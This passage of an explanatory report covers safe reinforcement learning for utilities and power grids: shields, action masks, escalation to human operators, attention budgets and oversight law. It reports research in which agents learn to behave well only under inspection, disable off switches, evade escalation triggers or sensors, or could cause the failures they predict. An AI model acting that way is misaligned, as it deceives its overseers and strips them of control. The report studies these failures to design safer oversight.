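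Any guarantee about consequences also requires a model that covers every disturbance the plant may face. A rule that names a forbidden action, such as "never isolate the control segment", needs no model, so it is easy to enforce but applies regardless of circumstances.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone. All three prevented every violation, while unprotected agents kept breaking the limits even after training had converged. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average. This may not hold in a plant, where a random permitted action could reboot a healthy controller.

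### When no action is permitted

The agent may reach a state where no action is allowed. The mask's formula then divides by zero, the projection has no solution, and the shield executes its substitute action even if it is unsafe.

The standard precaution is to look ahead to the states an action could lead to. Krasowski and colleagues allow an action only if each of those states also has a permitted action, so a plant that starts with a permitted action will always have one. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise guarantees safety only from a suitable starting state. A state can be unsuitable even if all readings are within their limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) distinguishes between states from which a backup policy can recover and states that still look safe but in which failure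 is already unavoidable. A tank that is 95% full is within its limit, but if the inflow valve takes ten minutes to close, the tank may overflow whatever the agent does.

This reasoning holds only for events that the model covers. A storm that brings down a power line, or an intruder who opens a valve, can put the plant in a state that the agent's own actions would never have reached. Designers therefore need a fallback. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes that a robot first stop, then back up to the last state that had a permitted action, then search more widely for a plan, and finally ask a person to take over. The paper recommends that developers report how often each fallback occurs, because a robot that stays safe only by constantly stopping is not useful. In infrastructure, even stopping is often not an option, since stopping the pumps can empty a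 tank and doing nothing leaves an intruder's settings in place.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, avoid an empty set by building the permitted actions around an existing controller that operators already trust. The agent may choose any action within a certain distance of the controller's, so the controller's own action is always available. Deviating uses up the allowance, and each step adds to it. The method guarantees that after h steps of any run

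agent's cost ≤ (1 + λ) × controller's cost + h × b

where λ and b here set how much extra cost the operators will tolerate. The proof needs known bounds on how sharply the plant and its costs respond to actions, and on how far a disturbance can spread under the old controller. The agent also gives up some reward that no amount of training will recover, and the loss can grow with the gap between the best policy and the old controller. The guarantee is only relative, too. If an intruder has falsified the controller's sensors, its action is still permitted and may still be wrong.

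### A shielded planner on a simulated power grid

Malik's April 2026 study is a useful test because it includes sudden line outages. A learned planner chooses switching actions, and a shield simulates each one a step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed its thermal limit (a load of 1.0). Malik compared this system with safety-only controllers and with a "flat" policy, which has no separate planning layer, in runs of up to 200 steps.

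| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak load | Rejections per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small grid, no outage | Flat policy | 164 | 0.92 | |
| | Flat policy with shield | 188 | 0.89 | |
| | Random actions with shield | 102 | 0.96 | |
| Small grid, line outage | Flat policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Flat policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Planner with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
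| Large unseen grid | Flat policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Planner only | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Planner with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After an outage, the shield tripled the flat policy's survival time, but the average peak load was still 1.14, above the lines' limit. This contradicts Malik's description of the limit as a hard invariant. The shield probably had no safe action to permit, because once a line is down, every available action may leave another one overloaded. In the paper's main text, the shield responds to a rejected action by searching for the safe action that changes the fewest controls, but in the appendix it does nothing, which would leave an existing overload in place.

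The planner seems to explain most of the perfect survival in the outage test, since the shield rejected only one of its actions in every four runs. Malik doesn't report how the planner did there without a shield, so this can't be confirmed. The policy also mattered more than the shield on the small grid without an outage, where random actions with a shield failed sooner than a trained policy without one. A shield can block an action that is about to cause an overload, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining actions are good.

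Malik trained the controllers on a 14-bus grid and moved them to a 118-bus grid without retraining. They all survived every step, and the unshielded flat policy had almost the same peak load as the full system. This result is encouraging for transfer but weak evidence for the shield, because the test had no outages and was evidently too easy to separate the controllers. The shield did lower the planner's peak load on the 118-bus grid from 0.98 to 0.87. On another unseen grid, the full system survived 190 steps on average with almost no rejections.

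### Masks and checks in network defence

In *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024) used action masks to restrict an agent defending a simulated ship's control network, which runs propulsion and chilled water. The agent can contain an infected machine, eradicate the infection, recover the machine, or wait. The masks forbid, for example, recovering a critical machine that is already online, or sending a new command to a machine that is still carrying out the last one.

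In the hardest setting, the mask raised the average reward per episode from −2.79 to −0.74. A defender following fixed rules written with a security expert scored −1.90. Training the masked agent on easier versions first raised its score to 0.14. In the easiest setting, the mask did not change the final score, but the masked agent reached it in under 100,000 steps instead of about a million.

Most of these masks remove pointless actions, so the agent gains by not spending training on them. One is closer to a proportionality rule, since it forbids containing or eradicating anything on a machine without an alert. In the hardest setting, however, an infected machine fails to raise an alert in a quarter of steps, and each machine has a 3% chance of a false alert per step. The mask therefore blocks some containments that would be right and allows some that are wrong.

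Wilson and colleagues implement the mask by adding a huge negative number to the score of each forbidden action. If the rules forbade every action, these numbers would cancel out, and the agent would choose as if there were no mask, or at random, depending on rounding. Their rules never forbid waiting, so this can't happen. The mask must also stay in place after training, because the agent hasn't learned what the masked actions do. Wilson and colleagues leave masks based on safety to future work.

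*Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) combines checks before and after acting for an agent that defends a simulated smart grid of 100 or 200 devices. The agent decides how many intrusion detectors to run and how suspicious a device must look before the agent wipes and reinstalls it. Before each action, a logic solver checks whether the detectors would stay within their energy budget and still cover every device. If an action fails this check, the agent receives a penalty without executing it and must choose again. The check raised the average reward by 17% to 70%, depending on the attacker, and the trained agent defeated the attackers in 99% of cases.

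The rule against wiping too many healthy devices can be applied only after the action, because the agent can't be certain whether a device was infected until it has wiped it. This rule therefore works as a penalty, while the solver can enforce the energy budget as a prohibition. The agent can also learn new prohibitions from experience. If ending a certain connection always causes an intolerable loss, the agent stops doing it, but only after causing that loss several times.

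Newer methods use a model to work out which actions to forbid, instead of a hand-written list. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of every action in every state of a small grid world and masks those above a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. Agents trained this way rarely broke the safety rule, while an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking it. When no model is available, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds one from data collected as the agent runs. The agent then has to try some actions outside the permitted set to learn whether they should be permitted, which is hard to justify on a working plant.

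### What an agent learns from being overridden

A shield changes what the agent learns as well as what it does. The agent might learn to avoid triggering the shield, or it might keep proposing forbidden actions indefinitely. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that which it does depends on the learning algorithm.

Q-learning moves its estimate for the executed action towards

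r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum in the Q-learning update covers every action in the next state, as if the agent were free to take any of them. Overrides don't enter the formula, so the agent learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. SARSA accounts for later overrides if its update uses the action that was actually executed next. States where an override is likely then get lower values, so the agent learns to avoid them. Evolution strategies, which test whole policies and keep those that score best, adapt to overrides completely.

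Langlois and Everitt tested an agent on a task with a flaw it could exploit. The agent could do the task in simulation or in reality. Doing it as intended earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw added 1 point in either setting. Before allowing a real attempt, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the attempt and the agent lost 3 points.

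| Algorithm | Where it chose to act | Conduct in simulation | Conduct in reality | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| SARSA with executed actions | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Honest | Exploits | 3 |

The highest-scoring policy had learned to behave well only under inspection. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's low-scoring result is preferable because it makes the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor. In a related test, Q-learning left an off switch alone, while the other two algorithms in the table disabled it.

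Ignoring overrides has its own dangers. In another test, a Q-learning agent drank a simulated bottle of whisky that made its later actions erratic, because it ignored the erratic actions as if they were overrides. Such an agent won't learn to protect its own controls from damage. It also stays dependent on the shield. If an engineer vetoed every isolation during training and the utility then removed the veto, the agent would start isolating at once. An agent that adapts to overrides might instead learn to wait until the engineer's shift ended. The convergence proofs cover only agents that store values in a table, so designers who use neural networks would have to test whether their agent ignores overrides or adapts to them.

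The choice partly depends on which action the training program records. If it records the proposed action, the override becomes part of the plant's behaviour, and even Q-learning adapts to it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that value estimates should be learned from the executed action, while *RECREG* (2026) notes that some earlier shields recorded the proposed one. Krasowski and colleagues got the best results by recording the proposed action and subtracting a penalty whenever the safety check intervened. On the drone task, this raised the reward and reduced interventions.

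*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why projections need such a penalty. In the pump example, the projection reduces requests for 25 and for 80 extra points of speed to 15, and both earn the same reward, so the agent gets no signal that one request was further out of bounds. A penalty proportional to the correction restores that signal. The penalty helped in most of the paper's tests, though it slightly hurt one algorithm in a navigation task where the best route ran close to the obstacles. An alternative is to build the projection into the policy so that training accounts for it, but this took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

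Together, these findings suggest that penalizing an agent when the shield intervenes is sensible if the agent can avoid the penalty only by proposing milder actions. If the agent can also influence the shield, for example by cutting off a sensor the shield reads, the penalty gives it an incentive to do so.

### Testing "never isolate the control segment"

In the utility's 90% alert, an agent that may never isolate the segment will block instead. This raises the total loss from 8 to 9 per alert, or by 2 units a day, and halves the harm to users. The rule is good on most days, but removing an option can't improve the best total achievable under the utility's figures. The ban therefore lowers the total loss only if those figures are wrong, for instance because the detector is overconfident or isolation does far more than 8 units of harm.

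Suppose an intruder takes over a contractor's remote-access gateway at 3 a.m. and sends the pumps commands that will burst a water main. The intruder changes address faster than the agent can block, and slowing the connections only delays the damage. Isolating the segment would stop the commands, and the pumps could run on their local settings until morning. But the agent is not allowed to isolate it, so the utility loses 10,000 units.

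To compare the rules, suppose such an attack comes once in ten years and a mistaken isolation actually does 200 units of harm, because staff can't monitor the pumps. An unrestricted agent stops the attack but isolates by mistake five times a year. A third rule allows isolation only when two independent sensors report forged pump commands. Under this rule, the agent isolates by mistake once a year and recognises nine attacks in ten.

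| Rule | Yearly loss from mistaken isolations | Yearly loss from attacks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No prohibition | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Never isolate | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Isolate only with two sensor reports | 200 | 100 | 300 |

The flat ban and no ban have the same average loss, but the ban's losses all come from one disaster. If such attacks were rarer, the ban would do better than no rule. But an attacker who learned of the ban could count on the agent following it, so the past frequency of attacks is a poor guide to future risk. The conditional rule does best here because the example assumes good sensors. An attacker who could forge both reports could make the agent isolate the segment at will.

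Managers can't simply lift the ban in an emergency and leave the choice to the agent. If a mask blocked isolation throughout training, the agent never tried it and has no useful estimate of its effects. Bans that seem reasonable separately can also conflict. During this attack, "never isolate the segment" and "never leave a pump under an intruder's control" together leave no permitted action unless someone has decided beforehand which one takes priority.

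A ban on isolation fails because it applies regardless of circumstances, and whether isolation is wrong depends on what else is happening. Prohibitions work better for norms that hardly any emergency would justify breaking and that a component can check from known facts before the agent acts. "Never run a pump above its rated pressure" is a good candidate. So is "never disable the channel that staff use to override the agent", because it is hard to construct an attack in which the only remedy is to lock the staff out.

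"Never cut off a legitimate user" does not work well as an absolute prohibition. When the agent has to act, it has only a probability that the user is legitimate, so no mask or shield can check the rule. Such a norm needs either a limit on how often the agent may be wrong or a threshold of evidence that rises with the potential harm. Isolation is easy to recognise as an action, but whether it is right depends on the evidence. The utility could forbid the agent to isolate without an operator's confirmation. This keeps the option open, but if no operator responds, the rule has the same effect as a complete ban.

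## Handing a decision to a human operator

The utility could allow its agent to isolate the control segment only after an operator confirms the decision. This is mandatory escalation, in which a fixed trigger sends the decision to a person, regardless of the reward the agent expects from acting alone. Other triggers might be an irreversible action, a connection that serves a hospital, or a sensor reading outside the range covered in training. In learned escalation, "ask an operator" is one of the agent's available actions. Asking carries a penalty, and the agent learns when the operator's answer is worth it.

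A mandatory trigger suits decisions that are rare and serious. In the earlier example, attacks caused a loss of 1,000 units a year under a complete ban on isolation, and an unrestricted agent lost as much through five mistaken isolations. Under a confirmation rule, operators would therefore receive about five requests a year. Suppose they always judge correctly but sometimes answer too late, and the agent treats silence as a refusal. If they answer 70% of requests in time, the expected loss is 300 units a year, the same as under the rule that requires two sensor reports. If they answer half in time, it is 500. If they approve every request, the loss rises to 1,000 because all five mistaken isolations go ahead.

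Designers can put the trigger outside the agent or inside it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes an external checker for office software agents that can escalate, pause, modify or roll back an action, defer it until some condition holds, or narrow the agent's permissions. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, instead have a language model consult written rules before each consequential action and then proceed, correct itself or escalate. They argue that this produces more consistent compliance than outside enforcement, but concede that the model may reach different decisions on the same case on different runs and that manipulated input can mislead it. A mandatory trigger has to work every time, so an external component seems the better place for it. In Tallam's design, an action goes ahead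 only if it passes every applicable check. That default is reasonable for office records but riskier for a plant, where a blocked action may leave an intruder in control of the pumps.

### What a question is worth

Learned escalation requires an estimate of what an answer is worth. Suppose a false block is priced at 25 units, the shadow price of the utility's limit of two a day, and the operator answers at once and is always right. Without help, the agent chooses the smaller of two expected losses. For an alert with a chance p of being an attack, it loses 100p by watching or 25(1 − p) by blocking. With help it loses nothing, so the value of asking is

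V(p) = min(100p, 25(1 − p))

| Chance of attack | Loss from watching | Loss from blocking | Value of an instant answer | Value if the connection stays open during a delay | Value if the agent blocks it during the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2 | 24.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| 90% | 90 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2 | 2.4 |

Asking the operator helps most for the 20% alerts, where watching and blocking are equally bad. For other alerts, the agent's own choice is usually right, so the operator's answer seldom changes what the agent does.

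The last two columns assume that the operator takes long enough for an attack to do 5% of its damage, or for a temporary block to do 5% of the harm of a full one. Waiting for an answer on a 90% alert then loses 2 units compared with blocking without asking. Blocking first and asking afterwards is better than either, because a legitimate user is cut off only until the operator replies. This works only for measures that the operator can reverse, which is a good reason to make irreversibility a mandatory trigger.

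With these values, an agent that never asks the operator loses 245 units a day. Asking about only the eight 20% alerts saves 160 of those units, and asking about the other 42 alerts saves the remaining 85. If each question took operator time worth 5 units, only the eight 20% alerts would be worth asking about. A utility that can't put a value on its operators' time could cap the number of questions instead. With a cap of five a day, the shadow price of attention is 20 units, because the agent could use a sixth question to ask about another 20% alert. With a cap of ten, the shadow price falls to 2 units, because the agent can already ask about all eight.

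Researchers have trained agents with both penalties and limits on asking humans for help, though mostly outside infrastructure. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises each question, sets a total budget for questions, and aims to have a robot ask only when its learning stalls or goes backwards. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) lets an agent ask up to a set number of questions without penalty and penalises each one beyond that. Agents with larger allowances completed more tasks but asked more questions than the tasks required.

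*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) adds that an agent can't decide when to ask for help based only on its chance of success, because help also changes the situations it meets later. At the utility, one answer about a contractor's new laptop might settle the next three alerts from the same machine. An early question can therefore be worth more than V(p), which treats each alert separately.

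### Operators who are tired or too trusting

Real operators make mistakes. Suppose the operator gives the wrong answer with the same probability for every alert, and the agent always follows the answer:

| Chance of attack | Value of asking, operator always right | Value of asking, operator wrong 10% of the time | Error rate above which asking does harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2 | −0.7 | 7.5% |
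| 20% | 20 | 16 | 50% |
| 90% | 2.5 | −6.8 | 2.7% |

Asking the operator about a 20% alert helps even if the operator is right only slightly more than half the time. For the other alerts, the agent is already right so often that asking a moderately careless operator leads to worse decisions.

The error rate also depends on how many decisions the agent hands to the operator. After a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, the UK's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before it. Nobody can assess an alarm every few seconds, and an operator can easily clear the queue by approving whatever the system suggests.

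Suppose the utility's operator can properly examine ten questions a day and approves the agent's recommendation on the rest. If the agent asks about all 50 alerts, in no particular order, the operator examines a fifth of them and saves 49 units. If it asks only about the eight 20% alerts, the operator examines them all and saves 160 units. Asking about everything puts a person's approval on record for every decision but yields less than a third of the benefit.

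TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reported from a security conference in August that security specialists have begun to doubt that human approval can keep up with large numbers of agents. This is a reason to ask for approval less often, but irreversible decisions still need a person.

Asking too rarely causes a different problem. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes operators of very reliable automation who fall "out of the loop". They stop following what the system is doing, and when they suddenly have to step in, they don't know what has gone wrong or where. With five isolation requests a year, the utility's operators could easily be in this condition when one arrives, so the utility would need to rehearse these requests with them.

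How a question reaches the operator also matters. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) proposes that an assistant consider the operator's current task and mental availability before interrupting, and that it present any uncertainty together with its probable cause, such as missing data or a poor forecast. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a control room in which the dispatcher receives a recommended action with its predicted effect and the model's confidence. The dispatcher can accept the action, ask for an explanation, or use simulation tools to look for another. A screen with only an "approve" button would make the dispatcher more likely to approve recommendations without thinking.

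### An attention budget for grid operators

Marot and colleagues, several of whom work at the French grid operator RTE, designed a competition held in 2021 to account for a human operator's limited attention. It was part of the series "Learning to run a power network", in which entrants submit agents that keep a simulated grid running. About 100 people took part. Each agent ran part of a standard test grid through 24 week-long scenarios in five-minute steps, while a simulated opponent disconnected a power line about once a day.

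The new feature was an alarm, which an agent could raise in one of three regions of the grid when it had little confidence in its own actions. Each alarm used up attention from a budget α:

- α falls by 1 when the agent raises an alarm.
- α recovers at 1.5 a day while the agent raises none, up to a maximum of 3.
- The agent can't raise an alarm if α is below 1.

An agent with a full budget can raise three alarms in quick succession but must then wait 16 hours for a fourth. The budget is part of the state, so an agent could in principle learn to save it.

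An agent that avoided a blackout for the whole week received an alarm score of 100, however many alarms it had raised. If there was a blackout, the agent scored well only if it had raised an alarm between 10 minutes and an hour beforehand. Marot and colleagues set the ideal at 35 minutes to give an operator time to study the problem. The agent lost part of the score for naming the wrong region, and a blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%.

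| | Winner | Runner-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little attention left for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Operating score | 59.8 | 54.7 |
| Alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |

The winning agent searched sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none relieved the overload. The runner-up looked only one step ahead and relied partly on rules that reacted to any overload, so it used up its budget faster. It also had a trained model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be at each moment.

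In six of the seven blackouts that scored −200, across both agents, the agent raised an alarm only ten minutes ahead, often just after an attack on a high-voltage line. In the seventh, the runner-up's last alarm came 75 minutes ahead and left it with no attention budget for another. Some of the valid warnings involved luck. In two scenarios, the agents had run out of budget after a well-timed alarm and would probably have raised another if they could.

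The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the days it kept the grid running, and had eight blackouts, so most of its alarms had no blackout to predict. Some of these may have marked real dangers that the agent then dealt with. The score doesn't separate them from needless alarms, because alarms in a week without a blackout don't affect it. No person was involved, and an alarm affected only the budget and the score, so the competition tested whether agents could time their warnings but not whether the warnings would help anybody.

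In another experiment, Marot and colleagues added the same simple alarm rules to an agent that did nothing and to one that simulated many possible actions. The better set of rules gave a valid warning in 21 of 24 scenarios for the first agent but only 13 for the second. An agent that never acts fails in obvious ways, as soon as a line is lost and others overload. A more capable agent solves these easy problems and fails in complicated ones, so a high rate of valid warnings partly reflects how weak the agent is.

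An attacker could use up this budget with decoys, just as they could use up a daily count of blocks. Three decoys in an hour would leave the utility's agent unable to ask the operator anything until the next day, so mandatory triggers should not count against the budget.

### Whether an agent could make its alarm come true

Rewarding an agent for accurate alarms might give it an incentive to cause the failures it has predicted. The 2021 scoring removes the simplest form of this incentive, since a perfectly timed warning before a blackout scores no higher than avoiding the blackout, and the blackout also lowers the operating score.

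The incentive returns once an agent is in trouble. Suppose it raised an alarm 35 minutes ago and has no attention left. If it lets the grid fail now, it gets the full 100 points for the alarm. If it keeps operating, with an even chance of getting through the week or failing later without a valid alarm, its expected alarm score is (100 − 200) / 2 = −50. The difference of 150 points is worth 45 points in the total score. To make up for that, continuing would have to raise the expected operating score by 64 points, more than the winner's average score.

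Marot and colleagues looked for signs of deliberate failure in the two best agents' blackouts and were reassured to find none. But neither agent was likely to learn this behaviour, because hand-written rules decided most of their alarms and, as far as the published descriptions show, neither was rewarded in training for making an alarm and a later blackout coincide. An agent trained on the whole score would be a better test of whether the behaviour develops.

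Designers can avoid rewarding a system for causing the failures it predicts by using separate models for forecasting and control. The forecasting model is scored on accuracy, and the model that runs the grid is scored only on how well the grid performs.

### Successors to the 2021 competition

Later work has moved some way towards this separation. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, found no paper by any of the 2021 winners on their methods, so most of what is known about those methods comes from the winners' presentations and code. A 2023 competition, which RTE organised with the Île-de-France region, used a full grid of 118 substations. Agents now had to raise an alert when they expected to be unable to cope with a line failure in the next hour. The opponent causes the failure, so the agent can't choose when it is tested, but its actions still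 affect whether the grid survives.

*Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (Artelys, 2024) describes the company's winning entry. Its agent scored 61.1 for alerts, against 49.0 and 46.6 for the next two. That lead decided the result, because the runner-up operated the grid slightly better, used renewable power much better, and finished less than a point behind overall. The alert scores aren't comparable with the 2021 alarm scores because the grid and the scoring had both changed.

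*Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) trained separate models to predict when an agent will fail, using about 40,000 failures by three agents on the 118-substation grid. The models used the grid's current state to predict, with 87% accuracy, whether a failure would occur within 25 minutes. Their error rate limits their usefulness in a control room. A grid that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so if a model were wrong on 13% of normal readings, it would raise about 37 false alarms a day, while the 2021 budget allowed 1.5.

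AI4REALNET, an EU research project, is developing tools of this kind for power grids, railways and air traffic control. It has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Its members include RTE and the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT (Bessa, 2026, *AINETUS*). LF Energy, an open-source foundation, lists proactive, explainable recommendations for control centres among the uses of the project's power-grid software, AINETUS.

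One component, AINETUS's *Forecast RL Agent Failure*, runs on the grid from the 2021 competition. It looks an hour ahead and estimates whether the agent would fail if a particular line went down. The estimate draws on two kinds of uncertainty. One is how unpredictable demand and generation are, and the other is how unfamiliar the state of the grid is to the agent. For the second, a neural network learns to imitate the agent and assigns an evidence score αᵢ to each of K possible actions. The unfamiliarity is then

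u = K / (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K)

which is close to 1 when the network has little evidence for any action.

Two language models turn these predictions into short rules, which the software translates into English for the operator. In one worked example in the software's documentation, the rule predicts failure when unfamiliarity is at least 0.79, but the English sentence wrongly says "at most". An operator who relied on the sentence would trust the agent in the states least familiar to it. In live tests, the software also simulates the loss of the line and prints a warning only if the simulation confirms the rule's prediction, which should reduce false alarms.

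It is not yet clear whether any of this helps operators. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, describes 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust, but gives no results from trials with operators. Bessa planned to bring the components together at RTE in April 2026.

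### Agents that learn to avoid or seek intervention

An agent that can ask for help may also learn to avoid being stopped. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this with a robot that has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human who may switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, and the robot is uncertain about U. Its incentive to wait is

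Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive. In that case, Δ equals the smaller of two amounts, the expected gain from good actions and the expected loss from bad ones, so it is never negative.

The values of asking calculated above are values of Δ. Blocking a connection instead of watching it is worth +100 if the connection is hostile and −25 if it isn't. If an alert has a 20% chance of being hostile, the expected gain from blocking is 0.2 × 100 = 20 and the expected loss is 0.8 × 25 = 20, so Δ is 20. If the chance is 90%, the expected gain is 90 and the expected loss is 2.5, so Δ is the smaller amount, 2.5.

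If the human makes mistakes, Δ can fall below zero, as it did for the operator who is wrong 10% of the time. The robot then does better by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise concludes that a robot has less reason to allow the switch if it is too sure of what the human wants and knows the human is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human has limited rationality, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

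At the utility, an agent that treats the operator's answer as evidence instead of an order would often ignore it. If an operator who is wrong 10% of the time calls a 90% alert harmless, the chance of attack falls only to 50%. The agent would still block, because blocking is the better choice above 20%. That is the right decision if the agent's 90% is accurate, but if the detector is badly calibrated, the agent overrules the person who could have corrected it. Learned escalation has the same weakness, because a confidently wrong agent won't ask. A mandatory trigger doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, which is probably the best argument for having one even where, by this calculation, it wastes the operator's time.

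**Private information.** Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a robot may also have reason to act alone when the human is perfectly rational but knows different things. In their example, a user wants an assistant to run code that deletes some files. Only the user knows whether the computer has version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely:

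| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user does best to approve only on version 2.0, which yields an average of 1 unit. The average rises to 1.75 units if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The user then knows that a request for approval means new code.

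Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information can lead the assistant to defer less. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the human can make every decision with no loss. This favours showing control-room operators the evidence behind an alert along with the recommendation, as far as they have time to read it. The result assumes a single decision, a rational human and questions that take no time or effort, and a night shift with a tired operator meets none of these conditions very well.

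**Learning from interruptions.** In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) study an agent that people sometimes interrupt during training. The agent may learn to prevent interruptions if they reduce its reward, for instance by disabling the button, or to seek them if they increase it. Orseau and Armstrong define safe interruptibility to exclude both behaviors, and prove that Q-learning already has this property and that SARSA needs only a small change. This holds for the same reason as Langlois and Everitt's results on overrides.

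An agent that is never penalised for passing decisions to a human operator will learn to pass on all of them. If every request to the operator is penalised, the agent may learn to disable the trigger for escalation, as an agent penalised for setting off a shield may do. Safe interruptibility solves only part of this problem. An agent should learn as though mandatory triggers did not exist, so that it has no reason to evade them, but it can learn when to ask voluntarily only from what happens after it asks.

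**Asking in unfamiliar situations.** An agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings can't learn safely by trial and error if some mistakes are permanent, because it can only find out whether an untried action is the best one available or disastrous by trying it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) introduced an agent that consults a supervisor instead. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extended the result from avoiding disaster to earning a high reward.

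Plaut and colleagues study an agent that asks a mentor what to do whenever its situation is unlike any it has met before, and otherwise relies on what it has learned in similar situations. They prove that, over time, both the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks fall towards zero. The proof assumes that similar situations call for similar actions and that the mentor always answers before the agent acts.

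The guaranteed improvement is slow when the agent observes many things at once. The bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. With one dimension, the agent needs 16 times as many steps to halve the bound on its average shortfall. With 50, the number of measurements the chiller agent reads, it needs 2¹⁰² times as many, far more than any plant could run. Real sensor readings tend to move together, so the effective number of dimensions may be much smaller, and the bound describes the worst case. Still, the theorem mainly shows that safe learning with a mentor is possible in principle. It also suggests that the agent will ask most of its questions early, so a utility could schedule its first weeks for when experienced engineers are available.

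### What law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for problems, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

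For infrastructure, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each action. The degree of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a utility could require the agent to hand over decisions in a few specified situations, give operators a stop button, and let the agent handle routine decisions. An operator who approves 50 requests a day without reading them would probably not be providing effective oversight.

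The rules may also leave out the utility's defence agent. A recital states that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, but it lists systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components. An agent that blocks connections could therefore be exempt from duties that apply to a pressure monitor, even though wrongly blocking a connection could cut off the monitor's readings.

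These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so a utility's deadline depends on whether that proposal is adopted.

The guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partner agencies is advisory, but it addresses plants more directly. It keeps people responsible for safety and recommends a human in the loop for important decisions and fail-safe mechanisms for when the AI goes wrong. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. Neither text specifies how many questions an operator can handle in a shift or what an agent should do when nobody answers, so the utility has to settle both before it switches the agent on.

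## Rewards and limits that miss what was meant

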